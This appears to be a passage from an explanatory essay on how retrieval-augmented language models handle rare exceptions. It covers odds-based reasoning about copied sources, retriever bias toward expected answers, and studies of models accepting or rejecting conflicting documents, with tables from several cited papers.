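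Odds show how much evidence is needed to overcome the prior. For a novelist who writes in Swedish, the prior favours Sweden over Finland as the birthplace by 19 to 1. Suppose a website gives Finland as the birthplace of 90% of the novelists born there, and wrongly gives it for 9% of those born in Sweden. An entry with "Finland" then favours Finland by 10 to 1, which lowers the odds for Sweden to 19 to 10, so Sweden is still more likely, at 66%. A matching entry on a second, independent website of the same quality brings the odds to 100 to 19 in favour of Finland, or 84%. A single entry in a good reference work could also make Finland more likely. If the work gives Finland for 99% of the Finnish-born and 0.5% of the Swedish-born, one entry favours Finland by 198 to 1 and raises its probability to 91%.

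If the second website copied its entry from the first, it would give Finland whether or not that was true, so the copy adds no evidence and Sweden stays ahead. A reader usually can't be sure whether it copied. If there is an even chance that it did, its entry favours Finland by only about 1.7 to 1, which leaves Sweden just ahead at 52%. A model that treated five copies as independent sources would multiply the odds by 100,000 instead of 10. The same mistake can entrench a false typical answer if several websites copied it from a biographer who guessed.

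Even with good sources, a retrieval system can get an exception wrong in three ways. The search may miss the document that records it, the model may reject that document, or the answer may mix the exception with the typical case.

### Finding the document

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen and colleagues asked ten models 14,000 questions about subjects that varied widely in Wikipedia page views. They then added to each question the Wikipedia paragraph that a search program ranked first. A 2.7-billion-parameter model given this paragraph did better on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects than the much larger GPT-3 did without it.

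For GPT-3, one search method corrected 17% of the answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases and 14% of the newly wrong ones. Another 49% of the answers were wrong with and without the search, and the paragraph contained the right answer in only 11% of these. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the search failing to find the right answer.

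Retrieval helped mainly with little-known subjects and sometimes made answers about famous ones worse. Mallen and colleagues therefore searched only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold set separately for each kind of question. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write background passages, answered 46.5% of the questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method without a threshold.

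Such a threshold may still miss exceptions. Models answered questions about a subject's country fairly accurately even when the subject was obscure, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to clues such as names. With a threshold chosen to maximise accuracy, a system could skip the search on these questions because the guess is usually right, and the remaining errors would be about people like Lindqvist.

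Another early approach searches a store of text before every token. Khandelwal and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour language model in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). It records each position in a large body of text together with the token that came next. To predict a token, it finds the recorded positions most similar to the current one, turns the tokens that followed them into probabilities, and mixes these with the model's own:

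probability = λ × probability from neighbours + (1 − λ) × model's probability.

Khandelwal and colleagues expected this explicit memory to help with rare patterns such as facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found that it made predictions of rare tokens worse. They used GPT-2 XL with a store of 117 million tokens and gave the neighbours a weight (λ) of 0.25. Prediction improved overall, but when the right token appeared fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave it a lower probability than the model did. Most of the rare tokens did not appear among the neighbours, and a token missing from the neighbours loses a quarter of its probability in the mixture.

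Mixing the model's predictions with those of retrieved neighbours in a fixed proportion also makes poor use of good evidence. If the model gives Finland 5% and every neighbour has Finland as the answer, the mixture gives Finland 29%, and the model still answers "Sweden". Rare tokens only roughly correspond to exceptions, since "Finland" is a common word even when it is an unusual answer.

Most later systems fetch whole passages. Keyword search matches the words in the question, while dense search converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are similar to the question's. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, compared the two on simple questions about people, places and organisations. The answer appeared in the top 20 passages 72.0% of the time with keyword search and 49.7% with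 dense search. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%. Dense search worked well for common names but quickly got worse as names became rarer.

When Sciavolino and colleagues trained the dense system on other people's birthplaces, its success rate on birthplace questions rose to about 74%, but its rate on a standard set of general questions fell from 80% to 63%. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) largely solved the problem on this benchmark by adding a second dense system trained to imitate keyword search. Rare subjects are still difficult for newer systems, according to *With Argus Eyes* (2026). One reason is that many obscure names differ only slightly in spelling, as *RPDR* (2026) illustrates.

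The prior can also affect the search itself, because dense retrievers are built from language models. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers with pairs of invented passages. For a question about Mukul Roy's citizenship, one passage stated that he was a citizen of India and the other that he was a citizen of Bulgaria. Both passages address the question, so a retriever unaffected by the prior would rank the passage with the more expected answer higher in about half of the pairs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked it higher in 94.6% of pairs, and DPR, the oldest of the eight, did so in 62.5%.

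In a harder test, the passage with the expected country did not address the question, as when "Mukul Roy died in India" was paired with a passage about Bulgarian citizenship. Qwen3-Embedding-8B still ranked the irrelevant passage first in 65.0% of pairs overall and 41% on birthplace questions alone. The other systems did so in 37% to 57% of pairs. The stronger the model's expectation, the more often this happened.

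A system that searches this way applies the prior twice, first when it ranks the passages and again when it reads them. How often this causes it to miss an exception is unknown. Avigad and colleagues used only cases in which the model's prior favoured the recorded answer, so the bias was toward the truth. A system that passes 20 passages to the model might also include both candidates. But the bias also appears in ordinary text. On questions with several right answers, all eight systems ranked evidence for an answer the model already favoured above evidence for the others.

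### How well do current models search?

Current models can run several searches and reword their queries. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same search engine and 1,884 questions, many about little-known subjects or requiring several steps. Gemini 3 Pro, which averaged 3.4 searches per question, answered 83.8% correctly, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5 and 73.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus. These scores do not show how much searching helped, because Cheng and colleagues used different questions to test models without search.

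In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without web search on 144 questions about facts that change. Web search raised accuracy from 48.6% to 70.1% for GPT-5.4, from 34.0% to 64.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 26.4% to 49.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gains were much smaller in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of expert knowledge, where web search added 1.5 to 5.2 points for five leading models.

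To find where the failures arose, Hu and colleagues reran the questions that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had missed. They first supplied only the documents with the right answer, then added the others that the search had returned. The main problem was that conflicting documents led the models to wrong answers on questions they had answered correctly from the right documents alone. More computation at the time of answering may not solve this. *SealQA* (2025), which tested models on questions with conflicting or unhelpful search results, found that it often brought no reliable gain.

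None of these tests separates exceptions from typical cases, so the scores do not show how many of the remaining errors fell on exceptions.

### Accepting or rejecting it

When a document contradicts the answer a model would give without it, either the document or the answer could be wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested both situations with 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They asked each question without a document, then with the correct document, and then with altered versions of it. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly different, clearly different or comical ones. The table shows the percentage of conflicts in which each model followed the document or kept its own answer. In the remaining conflicts, the model gave a third answer.

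| Model | Followed a false document | Kept its own right answer | Followed a true document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |

These 2024 models rarely kept a wrong answer when a single true document contradicted it. If a search finds only a clear statement that Lindqvist was born in Duluth, the model will usually give that answer instead of the one its prior favors. The models also accepted false documents, which was the larger problem.

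Models were less likely to follow a document when its value was further from their own answer. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document; the reference answer was 30 mg. It adopted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg again when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models were also less likely to follow the document when they were more confident in their own answer. For every 10-point rise in the probability of that answer, the chance of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

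A rule that blocks implausible falsehoods will also block some true exceptions, because both are improbable under the model's prior. Wu and colleagues showed this trade-off with a simple correction. They compared the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual confidence in that condition, and kept whichever answer ranked higher. The correction reduced the share of false documents that GPT-4o followed from about 61% to 21%, but increased the share of true documents it rejected in favour of its own wrong answer from about 4% to 17%.

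Overall accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the document was false in half of the conflicts that counted toward this score. If only the two errors above are counted, the correction prevents more errors than it causes only when false documents make up at least a quarter of all conflicts. The share may be lower for obscure people, because the model's own answer about them is often the wrong one.

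An unusual value deserves more doubt when a likely mistake could have produced it. A misplaced decimal point turns 30 mg into 300 mg, so a tenfold difference from the usual dose is a good reason for suspicion. A slip like that would not turn Gothenburg into Duluth, though a writer might give the wrong city by confusing two painters with the same name. A model that judged values only by their distance from the usual answer would not account for how such mistakes arise.

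Additional documents do not necessarily help. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, GPT-4o followed a false document less often, 38% of the time instead of 58%. But Claude Opus followed a true document less often, 78% of the time instead of 90%, and gave more answers that matched neither the document nor its original reply.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were more likely to keep their own answer when a document contradicted it if the fact changes over time or is disputed. These properties predicted resistance better than the subject's popularity, a rough measure of how familiar a model is with it. The models therefore tended to resist documents about changing facts, even though they need documents most for those facts.

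In controlled tests, Hu and colleagues always included the documents with the right answer and varied the other documents. Outdated pages contained answers that had once been true. Off-target pages contained answers to a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. The harshest tests also included old pages with new dates and pages with invented answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, with and without a step in which the model first judged each document and discarded the poor ones.

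| Documents added to the right ones | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 mini, with filter | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | – | 70.1 | – |
| Outdated | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| Also redated and invented | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Same, with sources hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

The filter greatly raised accuracy when many documents were false but slightly lowered it on the mixture of outdated and off-target pages. The dilemma predicts this pattern, although the losses amount to only four or five questions. A third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, judged documents poorly, and filtering cut its accuracy on the harshest mixture with visible sources from 34.8% to 19.8%.

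Models relied heavily on dates and source names in weighing documents. When Hu and colleagues swapped the source names of true and false documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 23.6 points. In the test with outdated pages, swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. A model that favors recent dates may give a redated copy of a page more weight than the original, because the copy looks like new evidence.

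### Combining it with the prior

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o answered that Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a congressional committee in 1975. When given a document that put the year at 1987, the model answered 1977. The true year was 1976. A year in a document is usually either right or wrong, so there is little reason to answer with a year in between. Wu and colleagues did not report how many of the third answers were blends of this kind. For Lindqvist, a blend might be a biography that calls him a Swedish painter born in Duluth. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) describes a similar risk, that a model will interpolate between fetched passages that disagree.

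Blending more commonly occurs in the probabilities, when a document makes the exception more probable but the typical answer remains more probable still. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, uses the same formula as prior-aware decoding, L + α × (L − W), where L is now a token's log probability with the document and W is its log probability without it.

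In terms of odds, context-aware decoding raises the document's evidence to the power 1 + α and leaves the prior unchanged. With α at 1, a document that favours Finland by 10 to 1 counts as 100 to 1, which puts Finland ahead by 100 to 19, the same result as two independent documents that each favour it by 10 to 1. This is right for a model that underweights its documents, treating evidence of 100 to 1 as if it were 10 to 1. For a model that already weighs them properly, it produces the same error as counting a copy of a document as a second source.

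Shi and colleagues tested the method with α set to 1 on questions paired with their original documents and on NQ-Swap, a test of whether a model follows an altered document. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original document, ordinary decoding | Original document, context-aware | Altered document, ordinary decoding | Altered document, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8 | 34.0 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
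| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8 | 32.1 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| OPT 30B | 29.4 | 35.5 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

The first three are base models that used documents poorly, and all improved even with unaltered documents. FLAN-T5, a tuned model that already used documents well, gained only four points with altered documents and lost three with unaltered ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN-T5's earlier training on the original questions, but the odds also imply a loss for a model that needs no correction. Current models are tuned too and usually follow a document when given only one, so they probably resemble FLAN-T5 more than LLaMA. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that the method also takes about twice as much computation.

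Later versions vary the strength of the correction. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) falls back on the prediction without the document when the document barely changes it and the model is confident, which protects answers that were already right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) objects that earlier methods all assume the document is trustworthy. It puts them into one formula:

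probability ∝ (probability without document)^(1 − τ) × (probability with document)^τ.

A τ of 0 ignores the document, 1 is ordinary decoding, and 2 is context-aware decoding with α at 1. For the novelist with a 10-to-1 document, Finland overtakes Sweden once τ exceeds 1.28. The proposal is to set the balance at each token based on signs of conflict between the two predictions. These signs can show that the document and the prior disagree, but a false document and one that correctly reports an exception may produce the same disagreement. Telling them apart requires information about the source, such as how often it is wrong and whether it copied its entry.
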